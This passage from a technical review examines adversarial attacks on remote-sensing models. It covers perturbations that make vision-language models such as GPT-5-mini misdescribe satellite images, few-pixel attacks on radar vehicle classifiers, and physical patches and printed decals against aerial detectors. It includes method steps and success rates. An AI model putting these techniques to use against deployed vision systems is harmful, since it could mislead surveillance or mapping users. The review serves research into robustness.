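Like Mixup-Attack, GeoThreat makes the features of one image resemble those of another. Its surrogates are five versions of CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match general images with their captions. The attack compares the two images in each surrogate, as a whole and patch by patch, prioritizing the patches that matter most for the change. It averages the results over the five surrogates and takes 300 small steps, with momentum. No pixel value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255, about three times the limit in Xu and Ghamisi's experiments.

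Fu and colleagues used 500 image pairs, each with one image from UC Merced and one from SIRI-WHU, another scene dataset. They asked each model for a one-sentence description of the altered image and of the target image. An AI judge scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. Without an attack, the success rate was zero.

| Model | Built for | UC Merced image altered | SIRI-WHU image altered |
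| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | general use | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | general use | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | general use | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | general use, commercial | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat | satellite images | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat | satellite images | 70.8% | 72.6% |

The best of the older attacks in the comparison reached 29.6% and 39.4% on GPT-5-mini. However, the threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient. GeoThreat's average similarity score on GPT-5-mini was only 0.50 in one direction and 0.61 in the other, so many of the descriptions probably only partly matched the target.

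GeoThreat partly tests transfer between training sets, because its surrogates weren't trained specifically on satellite images, while GeoChat and TeoChat were. The test is only partial because, as Fu and colleagues explain, such models typically reuse a pretrained image encoder, often CLIP itself. The target may therefore contain an encoder closely related to the CLIP model used to make the perturbation. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-5-mini, where the attack was least successful. The experiment also doesn't vary the satellite or the ground sample distance between surrogate and target.

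Training on satellite images gave no clear protection. In the description task, GeoChat and TeoChat were about as easy to fool as LLaVA-1.5. When Fu and colleagues asked the models to choose a label for AID images from a list, the two satellite models were more vulnerable than the general ones.

These results show that vision transformers and models adapted to satellite images are vulnerable to dense perturbations, at least at 16 levels. Their vulnerability at 5 levels or fewer is less clear. Fu and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, so their results don't cover the stronger models released since. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* still lists reliable performance under attack as an unsolved problem and calls for robustness tests designed for satellite images.

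## Few-pixel attacks on satellite images and how the sensor matters

Nobody seems to have published a one-pixel attack on a classifier of optical satellite scenes. Searches for one on EuroSAT, UC Merced, NWPU-RESISC45, AID and Sentinel-2 images found nothing, and the one remote-sensing study that Morshed and colleagues reviewed used hyperspectral images. The best evidence on few-pixel attacks comes from radar. Researchers changed fewer than eight pixels in images of 16,384 pixels, and five networks then misidentified most of the military vehicles shown.

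Morshed and colleagues still rate remote sensing as moderately vulnerable in their comparison of application fields. They rate the evidence for this as low, and because it comes from a single study, the vulnerability rating is little more than a guess.

### Optical images

The CIFAR-10 results can't fill this gap. A EuroSAT tile has four times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a label such as forest describes the whole tile, not one object in it. Both differences might make the attack harder, but a network with a few very sensitive spots could still fail. The experiment wouldn't be difficult, since EuroSAT is public and its tiles are small, but it would need more queries per search. The roughly 40,000 that Su and colleagues allowed would come to only about ten per pixel.

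The closest work on scene classification is *基于稀疏差分协同进化的多源遥感场景分类攻击* (roughly, "Attacking multi-source remote-sensing scene classification with sparse differential coevolution"). It starts from the observation that people often use the same network designs for images from different sources. Conventional attacks can fool a classifier of single-band images, but they compute the changes for each band separately. The proposed attack uses a method related to differential evolution to search for a sparse pattern that stays consistent across the sources. Because it targets several sources together, it doesn't show whether changing a few pixels would fool an ordinary optical classifier.

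In *Local Pixel Attack Based on Sensitive Pixel Location for Remote Sensing Images*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used purely optical images but attacked object detectors rather than classifiers. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, such as a plane or vehicle, and labels the box, whereas a classifier labels the whole tile. The attack was meant to make the detector classify objects as background, so that they disappeared from its output.

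Their attack needs the detector's gradients and works as follows.

1. Cut the large image into overlapping pieces that fit into the computer's memory.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and, for each pixel, add up the absolute gradients of its three colour values. The sum is the pixel's sensitivity.
3. Smooth this map slightly and keep the most sensitive pixels in and around the boxes that the detector drew.
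4. Change only those pixels, using a version of Carlini and Wagner's method.
5. Reassemble the image, cut it up again and repeat. Without the new cut, changes made in one piece would overwrite those made in its neighbour wherever the two overlap.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 images from DOTA, a public collection of overhead images with marked objects. They attacked two detectors, Gliding Vertex and ROI-Transformer, and varied which pixels the attack could change.

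| Pixels the attack could change | Share changed, Gliding Vertex | Share changed, ROI-Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 small squares at random places | 4.27% | 4.27% |
| 10,000 small squares at random places | 8.26% | 8.26% |
| Sensitive pixels anywhere in the image | 7.63% | 7.33% |
| Sensitive pixels inside the detected boxes | 2.82% | 2.29% |

The choice of pixels mattered a great deal. Changing sensitive pixels anywhere in the image reduced the detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, by 27 and 22 points more than the 10,000 random squares did, while covering slightly less of the image. Changing sensitive pixels inside the boxes was even more effective, reducing the score by 45 and 47 points more than the 5,000 random squares did. More than 80% of the objects disappeared from both detectors' output.

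With suitable settings, the local attack changed less than 4% of the pixels and came within 5 points of the whole-image attack on mean average precision, though its vanishing rate was up to about 11 points lower. Perturbations made on Gliding Vertex transferred better to ROI-Transformer when they were local, but local perturbations made on either detector transferred slightly worse than whole-image ones to a third detector, BBAVectors.

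But 3% of a 3,000 × 3,000 satellite image is 270,000 pixels, and even 3% of a EuroSAT tile is 123. The experiment shows that an attacker with gradients can leave most of an image unchanged, but not that changing ten pixels would be enough. The attack was also on object detection, where the most sensitive pixels were concentrated around the objects, which made it easier to choose which pixels to change. In scene classification, a tile of forest or farmland may have no such concentration.

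The attack by Wang and colleagues on scene classifiers also used sensitive regions, but it changed the whole image, so it isn't evidence about few-pixel attacks either.

### Eight pixels in a radar image

*Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) directly tests attacks that change very few pixels in a radar image. The targets were networks that identify the type of a single vehicle in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image. The images came from MSTAR, a dataset that the US defence research agency DARPA published in 1996. It contains airborne radar images of ten types of Soviet military vehicle, seen from different directions. Wan and colleagues resized every image to 128 × 128 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel.

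They trained five convolutional networks on MSTAR's 2,747 training images. On the 2,426 test images, these networks were between 96.17% and 98.72% accurate.

Most sparse attacks run a new search for each image. Wan and colleagues instead trained a second network, the generator, to produce the perturbation in one step.

1. The generator compresses the radar image to a 32 × 32 grid of features and then expands it to full size in two separate branches.
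2. One branch outputs how much to change each pixel.
3. The other branch outputs a score for each pixel. A threshold turns the scores into a map R of ones and zeros, where 1 means "change this pixel".
4. The two outputs together give the perturbation. The program adds it to the image, submits the result to the network under attack and adjusts the generator to lower the loss.

The loss has three parts:

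L = λ₁ · L_attack + λ₂ · ‖x′ − x‖₂ + λ₃ · ‖R‖₁.

The weights λ set the balance between the parts. The second part is the L2 size of the perturbation. The third is the sum of the map R, which contains only ones and zeros, so it equals the number of changed pixels.

Wan and colleagues write the first part of the loss as the negative logarithm of the combined confidence in all the wrong classes, or L_attack = −log(1 − p), where p is the confidence in the correct class. It equals 3.9 at p = 98%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.05 at 5%. Flipping a confident label therefore lowers the loss a lot, but reducing p much further after that lowers it very little. The generator can then lower the loss mostly by changing fewer pixels or changing them less.

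A tiny change in a pixel's score almost never turns a 0 into a 1, so the threshold's gradient is zero nearly everywhere, which makes training difficult. Wan and colleagues don't explain how they got around this.

They compared their attack with SparseFool and three older radar attacks. The radar attacks change only certain parts of the image, usually the vehicle, which they locate by texture, brightness or another form of segmentation.

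| Measure | Wan and colleagues' attack | Best result among the four older attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pixels changed | under 0.05%, or about 8 pixels | 0.15%, or about 25 pixels |
| Images that GoogLeNet still recognised | 4.58% | 12.24% |
| Structural similarity to the original, InceptionV3 | 0.9896 | 0.9892 |
| Time per image | under 0.0025 seconds | 0.0971 seconds |

Wan and colleagues call their main measure the "attack success rate", but their formula gives the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower value means a more successful attack. This share was below 13% for all five networks. The abstract says above 13%, which must be a misprint. If they attacked the full test set, they made each network misclassify at least 86% of the images it had previously classified correctly, and GoogLeNet at least 95%.

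These are very high rates for so few pixels. Eight pixels out of 16,384 is half the share that a single pixel makes up in a CIFAR-10 photograph. But the attack isn't directly comparable with Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack, which Wan and colleagues mention but don't test on MSTAR, so we don't know how often one pixel would be enough there. Wan and colleagues also trained the generator using gradients, which the one-pixel attack doesn't need, and they leave attacks without gradient access to future work.

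Their claims about speed and concealment also need some care. The 0.0025 seconds doesn't include training the generator. Structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, hardly distinguishes the attacks and isn't very sensitive to the number of changed pixels. When Wan and colleagues removed the loss term that limits this number, the generator changed every pixel, yet the similarity fell only slightly.

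Networks trained on MSTAR may also be easier to fool than networks trained on other radar data. *Sparse adversarial attack of SAR image* argues that SAR classifiers tend to overfit because they learn from small datasets, and that small changes can then easily cause errors. MSTAR has 2,747 training images for ten classes, so overfitting is plausibly part of the explanation. Attacking a network trained on far more radar images would help separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of scarce data.

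Work on sparse radar attacks continues. *General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints* (2025) reports better results than earlier methods.

Attacks on radar images can also transfer between networks. *MAS-PD* (2025) reports an average success rate of 68.82% across vision transformers for SAR images, while no competing method averaged more than 50%. On convolutional networks, it averaged 67.14%, while the others averaged less than 40%. However, these results don't show whether an eight-pixel perturbation made for one network would fool another.

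### Why a lone bright pixel may match no radar echo

A digital attack can set any pixel to any value, but a radar can't produce every such image because of how it forms them.

Each SAR pixel combines the echoes from everything in a small patch of ground. An echo is a wave, with a strength and a phase (its position in the cycle of peaks and troughs). Rough ground contains many small reflectors at slightly different distances from the radar, so some of their echoes reinforce each other and others cancel. This gives even a uniform field a grainy pattern of bright and dark pixels, called speckle. Unlike electronic noise, speckle is nearly the same each time a radar repeats its path exactly over unchanged ground.

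In the standard model of speckle, the chance that a pixel's intensity exceeds k times the average is e^(−k). For k = 8 that is about 0.03%, which gives five or six such pixels in a 128 × 128 image. A few very bright pixels are therefore normal in a radar image, and a person might see nothing odd about one more.

Some objects are much brighter than speckle. Three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inner corner of a box, reflect the wave straight back to its source. For triangular plates with edges of length a, the corner's radar cross-section, a measure of how bright it appears, is at most 4πa⁴ / (3λ²), where λ is the radar wavelength. With edges of 30 cm and a wavelength of 3.1 cm, this is about 35 m², as bright as a metal sphere almost 7 m across. Vehicles have many corners and edges, and their strongest reflections, called scattering centres, give a network much of the information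 it can use to tell vehicle types apart.

An attacker could thus make a real spot brighter with a small piece of metal. Making exactly one pixel brighter is another matter. In the simplest model, a reflector of strength A at position (x, y) returns the signal

E(f, θ) = A · exp(−j · (4πf / c) · (x cos θ + y sin θ)),

where f is the radar frequency, θ the viewing angle, c the speed of light and j the imaginary unit. The radar measures E over a limited range of frequencies and angles, and a computer turns these measurements into an image, roughly by an inverse Fourier transform. Because the ranges are limited, even a perfect point comes out as a small blob with faint ripples around it.

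MSTAR images have a resolution of about 0.3 m and pixels about 0.2 m apart, so the blob from one reflector covers more than one pixel. A lone bright pixel with unchanged neighbours is finer detail than the radar can resolve, so no arrangement of objects on the ground would normally produce it.

Wan and colleagues argue that their attack is physically feasible because someone could place absorbing or strongly reflecting material around the vehicle. They didn't try this, and the blob isn't the only obstacle. Their generator needs the finished radar image as input, so an attacker would have to know in advance what the radar would record, including its viewing direction. The attacker would also have to position the material extremely precisely. The wave travels to the reflector and back, so moving the reflector a quarter of a wavelength towards the radar, less than 1 cm here, reverses the phase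 of its echo, and an echo that would have brightened a spot could darken it instead. Absorbing material can only remove an existing echo.

None of this protects a system if the attacker can edit the image file after the radar has formed it, because a lone bright pixel is then as easy to create as any other.

An attack that follows a scattering model would search over reflectors instead of pixels. Each candidate would specify a position and a strength for every added reflector. The program would compute the reflectors' echoes from the formula above, add them to the vehicle's echoes, form an image as the radar does and submit it to the classifier. Differential evolution could run this search with three numbers per reflector, compared with five per pixel in the original one-pixel attack. More detailed scattering models also describe the length and orientation of edges, which adds a few more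 numbers.

A reflector attack is most naturally measured by the number of reflectors, since each one changes several pixels. It can't do better than the best attack that edits the same number of pixels freely, because free editing can produce every image that reflectors can. High success rates in the digital experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a few pieces of metal would work. As Wan and colleagues describe them, none of the older attacks in their comparison is limited to changes that reflectors can make, so they don't show how much this limit would lower the success rate.

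### Thirteen values in one pixel

Changing one pixel in a 13-band Sentinel-2 image means choosing 13 values instead of the three in an ordinary photograph. With 256 levels per band, this raises the number of possible settings for a pixel from about 17 million to about 2 × 10³¹. Differential evolution would have to search over 15 numbers, two for the position and 13 for the bands, which is the same as in the three-pixel attack on photographs.

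More bands may also give the attacker more influence. If a classifier were linear and gave equal weight to every value, changing all 13 bands of a pixel would move its score 13/3, or about 4.3, times as far as changing three. This advantage disappears if the classifier's weights are smaller because it has more inputs. Only an experiment on a trained network could show which effect is larger.

The change would also be easier to hide. An attacker could leave the red, green and blue bands alone and make extreme changes to the other ten, and the pixel would look the same in an ordinary colour view. In the linear example, this would keep 10/13 of the effect, or 77%. The glaring dot, which is the usual objection to one-pixel attacks, would be visible only to someone who checked the other bands.

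The sensor couldn't have recorded most of these changes, though, because nine of its 13 bands are coarser than 10 m. Each measurement covers the area of four 10 m pixels in a 20 m band and 36 in a 60 m band. Stacking all 13 bands on one grid requires resampling the coarser ones. A change to a single 10 m pixel in a 60 m band is therefore impossible in the original measurements, much like a lone bright pixel in a radar image. An attacker who wanted a change that was both invisible in a colour image and consistent with the sensor's resolution would have only the 10 m near-infrared band left.

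Real surfaces limit the choice further. For example, healthy plants reflect little red light but a lot of near-infrared, and values in neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together. Most of the 2 × 10³¹ combinations match no material on the ground. As with radar, this limits attackers only if they have to alter the scene rather than the file.

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) studies attacks on a classifier that uses all the bands of an image to label the whole image cloudy or not cloudy. This is close to scene classification with two classes. Satellites can use such detectors to avoid sending down images in which clouds hide the ground, so a false "cloudy" could mean the user never receives the image. However, detecting clouds is much simpler than classifying land use, and the results may not carry over to a classifier with ten or more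 classes.

A comparison between bands is missing. Researchers could train a classifier on all 13 bands of EuroSAT and run the one-pixel attack on the visible bands alone, on the near-infrared alone and on all 13 together. Some experiments have tampered with chosen bands in backdoor attacks, a form of data poisoning that plants a hidden trigger, but they provide little evidence about how easily an attacker could fool a cleanly trained model.

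### When one pixel is the whole input

"Single-pixel attack" can mean something different for hyperspectral images. Each pixel's values form a spectrum, and different minerals, crops and building materials have different spectra. Many classifiers therefore label each pixel separately to map land cover. The simplest receive only the spectrum of the pixel they are labelling.

For such a classifier, the pixel is the entire input, so a faint change to all 200 bands of its spectrum is a dense perturbation. The sparse equivalent would change a single band. Measuring L0 size in pixels is not useful here, because every possible attack has size 1.

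The short input also changes the earlier arithmetic on faint perturbations, because there are fewer small changes to add up. With 200 values, changing every band by 8 levels out of 255 moves a linear score with equal weights about 6 times as far as changing one band over its full range. On a EuroSAT tile, the dense perturbation had 129 times the effect of a single pixel. If the classifier prefers the correct class by 2 points, as in the river example, the weights would have to average about 0.32 for a change of 8 levels in every band to close the gap. That is 32 times the value assumed for the river tile. Networks with so few inputs may well have larger weights, so this doesn't make them safe, but the argument that faint changes work because images have so many values is weaker here.

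Other hyperspectral classifiers look at a small patch around the pixel they are labelling. Changing one pixel in the patch is much like changing one in a photograph, except that the centre pixel may matter more than the rest because it is the one being labelled. The patches also overlap. If they are 25 × 25 pixels and the classifier moves across the scene one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the edge belongs to 625 patches. Changing one such pixel could therefore affect up to 625 labels on the map, though most may stay the same.

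In the hyperspectral study covered by Morshed and colleagues' review, Peng and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier of this second kind. They tested an "improved one-pixel attack" on three datasets against HybridSN, a network that applies filters both across the patch and along the spectrum. According to the review, the attack was 15 to 20% better than FGSM and BIM in attack success.

The 15 to 20% figure is hard to interpret. Morshed and colleagues list it among the strengths of a defence that the same study proposed, but a defence shouldn't raise the success rate of attacks. More likely, the one-pixel attack succeeded more often than FGSM and BIM did. If so, this is the reverse of what Su and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where FGSM was far more successful than the one-pixel attack. The reversal could be due to the larger number of values in a hyperspectral pixel, changes to the centre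 pixel, or a strict limit on the strength of FGSM and BIM. The review doesn't give enough detail to tell which, and it also lists the study among those that used MNIST digits, so I would treat the figure only as a lead worth checking.

Research on the robustness of hyperspectral classifiers is still young. *Adversarially robust hyperspectral image classification* (2021) describes itself as the first work on the subject that its researchers knew of. It proposes a classifier that samples bands at random and uses the shape of the spectrum. *Towards Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Images* (2025) still found that the field seemed to have neglected robustness, although a few groups had shown that adversarial examples also work on hyperspectral data.

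### The evidence by sensor

Researchers have attacked different targets for different sensors, and the sensors' images also have different properties, so the results below don't rank the sensors by vulnerability.

| Sensor | What researchers attacked | Pixels changed | Finding | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optical, whole scenes | no published one-pixel test found | none | none | whether one or a few pixels can change the label of a EuroSAT or UC Merced tile |
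| Optical, object detection | two detectors on DOTA (Liu and colleagues) | under 3% of the image | more than 80% of objects vanished | whether a handful of pixels would be enough |
| Radar | five vehicle classifiers on MSTAR (Wan and colleagues) | fewer than 8 of 16,384 | under 13% of images still recognised | one pixel, attacks without gradients, real reflectors, satellite radar scenes |
| Multispectral | a cloud detector with one label per image | no one-pixel test found | shows interest in the problem, but not how few pixels are enough | one pixel in 13 bands, and which bands matter most |
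| Hyperspectral | HybridSN, which labels a pixel from its patch (Morshed and colleagues) | 1 per patch | reportedly more successful than FGSM and BIM | a clear success rate, and changes to single bands of one spectrum |

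## A fixed patch on the ground seen at different resolutions

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to change something on the ground, where size is measured in metres rather than pixels. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) simulated such an attack with square patches 30 to 50 m wide, without building a physical patch. In their strongest test, a satellite image classifier assigned the attacker's chosen label to 53.1% of the images. They scaled each patch to its image's resolution, so their results relate pixel counts to distances on the ground.

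Czaja and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples in satellite images taken in visible light. They thought it implausible that an attacker could faintly change a whole scene in the physical world, because a satellite image can be more than 10 km across. A practical attacker would more likely alter a few modest-sized areas.

### One patch for many satellite passes

A satellite returns to the same place every few days or weeks, and the place looks different each time because crops grow, shadows move and the viewing angle may change. An attacker who leaves a patch on the ground needs it to work in all of these images.

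The fMoW dataset suits this problem because it has repeated images of the same sites. Czaja and colleagues kept only sites with at least eight usable images. In a usable image, the satellite looked down at less than 30 degrees from vertical, clouds hid less than 20% of the scene, and the sun stood at least 60 degrees above the horizon. The classifier also had to label the image correctly before the attack. This left 66 image sequences.

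The attack was white-box and targeted a convolutional network that the creators of fMoW had trained on colour images. Each patch was a flat, opaque square made of single-coloured square elements 0.5 m wide. The smallest patch had 60 elements along each side (3,600 in total), and the largest had 100 (10,000 in total). The program placed the patch in the centre of every image and scaled it using the image's ground sample distance.

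All attacks were targeted. Czaja and colleagues chose the four target labels (crop field, hospital, office building and park) before running any attacks, to cover both rural and urban scenes.

### Optimising over several views

Researchers usually make a patch robust by applying random simulated changes, such as rotations and different brightness levels, and optimising the patch for the average result. Czaja and colleagues instead used real images from different passes, which contain the changes that happened at the site, including ones that would be hard to simulate.

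The patch r* is the solution of

r* = argminᵣ Σᵢ [ J(tᵢ(xᵢ) ⊕ tᵢ(r), ℓ) + λ · d(tᵢ(xᵢ) ⊕ tᵢ(r)) ],

where the sum runs over the views used to make the patch, and all pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Here xᵢ is the scene on pass i, and tᵢ is the imaging process that turns the scene or the patch into pixels. The symbol ⊕ means that the patch covers the pixels beneath it instead of being added to them. J is the usual classification loss, here for the wanted label ℓ.

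The program searches for one pattern that makes the classifier confident in the target label across all the chosen views together, without standing out too much. The penalty d has two parts, one favouring colours close to those of the original scene and the other favouring patterns that follow its strong edges, such as rooflines and shadows.

Summing the loss over all views can change which patch an attacker chooses. Suppose patch A gives the wanted label 99% confidence on the first view but only 1% on the next three, while patch B gives it 60% on all four. With J = −log p and no penalty, A has the lower loss on the first view (0.01 against 0.51), but B has the lower total over all four (2.0 against 13.8). An attacker with only the first image would choose A, which fails on the other three views.

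### Results

Czaja and colleagues made each patch from either the first image of a sequence or the first four. Total error counts every wrong label, including the one the attacker wanted. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of wrong labels that matched the attacker's choice.

| Elements per side | Patch width | Images used to make the patch | Targeted success | Total error | Errors with the wanted label |
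| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% | 31% |
| 80 | 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% | 36% |
| 100 | 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% | 38% |
| 60 | 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% | 61% |
| 80 | 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% | 72% |
| 100 | 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% | 79% |

Using four images instead of one raised targeted success by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. Total error rose by much less, so the extra images mainly helped the attacker get the intended wrong label.

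Some of this gain may come from how the images were counted. Czaja and colleagues say they measure an attack across the entire sequence, which would include the images used to make the patch. In a sequence of eight, a patch that worked only on the images used to make it would score 12.5% if made from one image and 50% if made from four. These scores are not far from several of the published rates. The sequences may be longer than eight, in which case these scores would be lower and the patches must have worked on more new images. But the paper gives no separate rate for new images, the rate an attacker would care about most.

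If the rates do cover whole sequences, they imply a minimum success rate on images that a patch wasn't made from. Even if the 50 m patch made from one image always succeeded on that image, it must have produced the wanted label on at least 8% of the others to reach 19.2% overall. For the version made from four images, the minimum is 6%. The patches caused errors of any kind on the other images much more often. The 30 m patch made from one image did so on at least 29% of them.

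The carefully chosen pattern may account for little of that 29%, though. An opaque square in the middle of the image hides whatever was there, often part of the building that the classifier has to recognise. Czaja and colleagues didn't test a plain or random square of the same size, so the total error rates don't show how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering up the scene. This problem affects the targeted rates less, because a random square would seldom produce one particular label out of 63.

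### Why more pixels helped

Success depended strongly on the type of site. Attacks tended to fail on stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks, which are large. The classifier's preprocessing resizes every image to 229 × 229 pixels, so each pixel in an image of a large site covers more ground, and a patch of fixed width on the ground covers fewer pixels. Czaja and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the patch covered more pixels.

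The table gives the figures for the 50 m patch on three invented scenes. Its last column uses the earlier linear calculation with equal weights, where changing k of P pixels over their full range has the same effect as changing every pixel by k/P of that range.

| Width of scene | Ground sample distance after resizing | Pixels covered by the patch | Elements averaged into each pixel | Dense change with the same effect |
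| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 m | 0.87 m | 3,278 | 3 | 16 levels out of 255 |
| 500 m | 2.2 m | 524 | 19 | 2.5 levels |
| 1,000 m | 4.4 m | 131 | 76 | 0.6 levels |

The patch has as much influence as a fairly strong dense attack in the smallest scene, but less than a dense change of a single level in the largest. The attacker also loses control over detail, because although they can still colour 10,000 elements, the classifier receives only averages of about 76 at a time, and most of the pattern is lost.

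The relevant resolution is therefore that of the image the classifier receives. If a satellite records a stadium at 0.5 m per pixel but the program shrinks the image to 4 m per pixel, the patch must work at 4 m per pixel.

Czaja and colleagues reasonably describe the link between pixel count and success as a hypothesis that their data support. All images have the same number of pixels after resizing, so a patch that covers fewer pixels also hides a smaller share of the scene. Different kinds of site also have different labels, and some labels may be harder to change. A cleaner experiment would test the same site and patch at several resolutions.

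Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a similar case for vehicles seen from the air. They placed a decal on a vehicle's roof or another flat upper surface and viewed it from different heights. The decal covers the same part of the vehicle at any height, but it spans fewer pixels from higher up. With the camera looking almost straight down, the attack's success rate against a network that labels every pixel of the image fell steadily as height increased.

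| Height of the camera | Vehicle views attacked | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 to 30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

Doubling the height doubles the ground sample distance and leaves the decal with a quarter of the pixels. An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the decline comes from the loss of the adversarial pattern. The test was simulated and used only three vehicles, but its result is in the same direction as that of Czaja and colleagues and is harder to explain by how much of the object the patch hides.

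### When the images don't line up

The program uses the ground sample distance to set the size of the patch, but the fMoW images of a site aren't precisely aligned. The centre of one image may be several metres from the centre of the next, so the simulated patch shifts a little relative to the buildings and roads around it.

In one sequence showing a helipad, a patch made the classifier mislabel the first image as "office building", though the attacker wanted a different label. With the same patch on a second, very similar image, the classifier correctly labeled it "helipad". Czaja and colleagues present this pair as an example of the alignment problem. The pair is consistent with that explanation, but the two images also differ in other small ways, and a single pair can't show which difference mattered.

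Misalignment probably made the simulation harder for the attacker than the real world would be in this respect. A real patch stays fixed on the ground, so even if it appears in a different part of the image from one pass to the next, it moves together with its surroundings. Optimising over four images may have helped partly because it made the patch robust to shifts that a real patch would never undergo.

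### What one pixel covers on the ground

A pixel's area on the ground is the square of the ground sample distance, so it grows quickly as images get coarser.

| Ground sample distance | Ground area of one pixel | Pixels in a 30 m patch | Pixels in a 50 m patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m (UC Merced) | 0.09 m² | 10,000 | about 27,800 |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m² | 3,600 | 10,000 |
| 10 m (sharpest Sentinel-2 bands) | 100 m² | 9 | 25 |
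| 20 m (other Sentinel-2 bands) | 400 m² | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 60 m (coarsest Sentinel-2 bands) | 3,600 m² | 0.25 | 0.7 |

On a UC Merced image, a one-pixel attack would correspond to changing a spot the size of a large floor tile. On a EuroSAT image, it would correspond to changing 100 m², about the area of eight parking spaces. Both attacks have the same L0 size, but the EuroSAT attack covers more than 1,000 times as much ground.

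The same object can also be a sparse perturbation for one sensor and a large patch for another. A 30 m square would cover about 15% of a UC Merced tile, which is 77 m wide. On a EuroSAT tile, which is 640 m wide, it would cover nine of 4,096 pixels, or 0.2%. Attacks that change about this many pixels in photographs often succeed, but they can choose the most effective pixels anywhere in the image and give each one any colour. A square patch changes nine neighbouring pixels, in a place where someone can reach the ground.

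The patches used by Czaja and colleagues are also not small in everyday terms. The largest is 50 m wide and covers 2,500 m², about a third of a football pitch. Even in the 1 km scene above, it covers more than 100 pixels, so their results provide little evidence about one-pixel attacks.

### Why one pixel can't be set cleanly from the ground

A white square of exactly 10 × 10 m, laid out to change one Sentinel-2 pixel, is very unlikely to line up with the sensor's pixels. If it's off by half a pixel in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four pixels. On ground with a brightness of 100, a square that would raise a pixel to 255 by filling it would instead raise each of the four to only about 139, assuming that pixel values are proportional to the light received. The satellite's next pass may divide the square differently.

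A larger square, 20 m wide and parallel to the pixel grid, always covers at least one pixel completely. But it takes up 400 m² and usually also changes the eight surrounding pixels, so the attack is no longer a one-pixel attack.

Czaja and colleagues avoided mixed pixels by assuming that every pixel belongs entirely to the patch or entirely to the scene. This matters little for a patch 60 pixels wide, because only about 7% of its pixels lie along the edge. The assumption is weakest for attacks that change very few pixels, since eight of the nine pixels in a patch three pixels wide lie along the edge.

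Optical blur spreads the change further. Light from one point on the ground reaches the sensor as a small spot, because the telescope's opening bends it slightly. The size of this spot depends on a quantity called optical Q, which Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, define as

Q = λ · (f / D) / p,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, f the focal length, D the diameter of the opening and p the width of one detector element. For a circular opening, the bright centre of the spot is about 2.44 · Q pixels wide. At Q = 1, that makes 2.4 pixels, so even a tiny bright object lights up several neighbours.

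Designers can choose a lower Q, which gives sharper images, but below a certain point fine patterns appear as coarser patterns that aren't really there. At a Q of 0.2, the spot would be only half a pixel wide. Telescope blur is therefore a serious obstacle with some sensors and a minor one with others. The atmosphere and the satellite's motion add more blur.

Real materials also limit which colours a patch can have, just as they limit the band values of a multispectral pixel. Paint, fabric and paper reflect only certain mixtures of light, and haze and shadow change how they look from above.

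Colour limits don't always weaken a larger patch. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce. They then optimised one decal with those colours and another with an evenly spaced set of digital colours. The printable decal did better than the other against three of six ordinary networks that label every pixel, but worse against some other networks. A patch with many pixels can make up for a missing colour by using a different pattern, but a single pixel can't, so colour limits would probably weaken it more.

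### Printed patches seen from above

Later researchers did print patches and photograph them from above, with mixed results. They attacked object detectors, mostly for vehicles, rather than scene classifiers.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, reported one of the first such tests. They put printed patches on the roofs of three cars, or laid three long strips around a car, and filmed from a building at about 40 m and from a drone at 60 m. They measured how much the white-box attack lowered the detector's score for the presence of a car.

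| Patch and place | Fall in score, random pattern (digital) | Fall in score, optimised pattern (digital) | Fall in score, optimised pattern (printed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25% to 79% |
| Strips around the car, side street | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |

On the side street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as the digital ones. The strips lost much of their effect, and results in the car park varied widely between cars. In the digital tests, random patterns alone lowered the score by 22% to 51%. Du and colleagues didn't film a printed random pattern, so some of the fall in the printed tests may come just from covering the roof.

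Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, got the opposite result. They fixed printed patches 1.2 m wide to a Jeep, laid others along its route through a California desert, and filmed from a drone, mostly at about 120 m. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The digital patches did work, even when pasted into the desert images, and close-up phone pictures of the printed patches also caused false detections.

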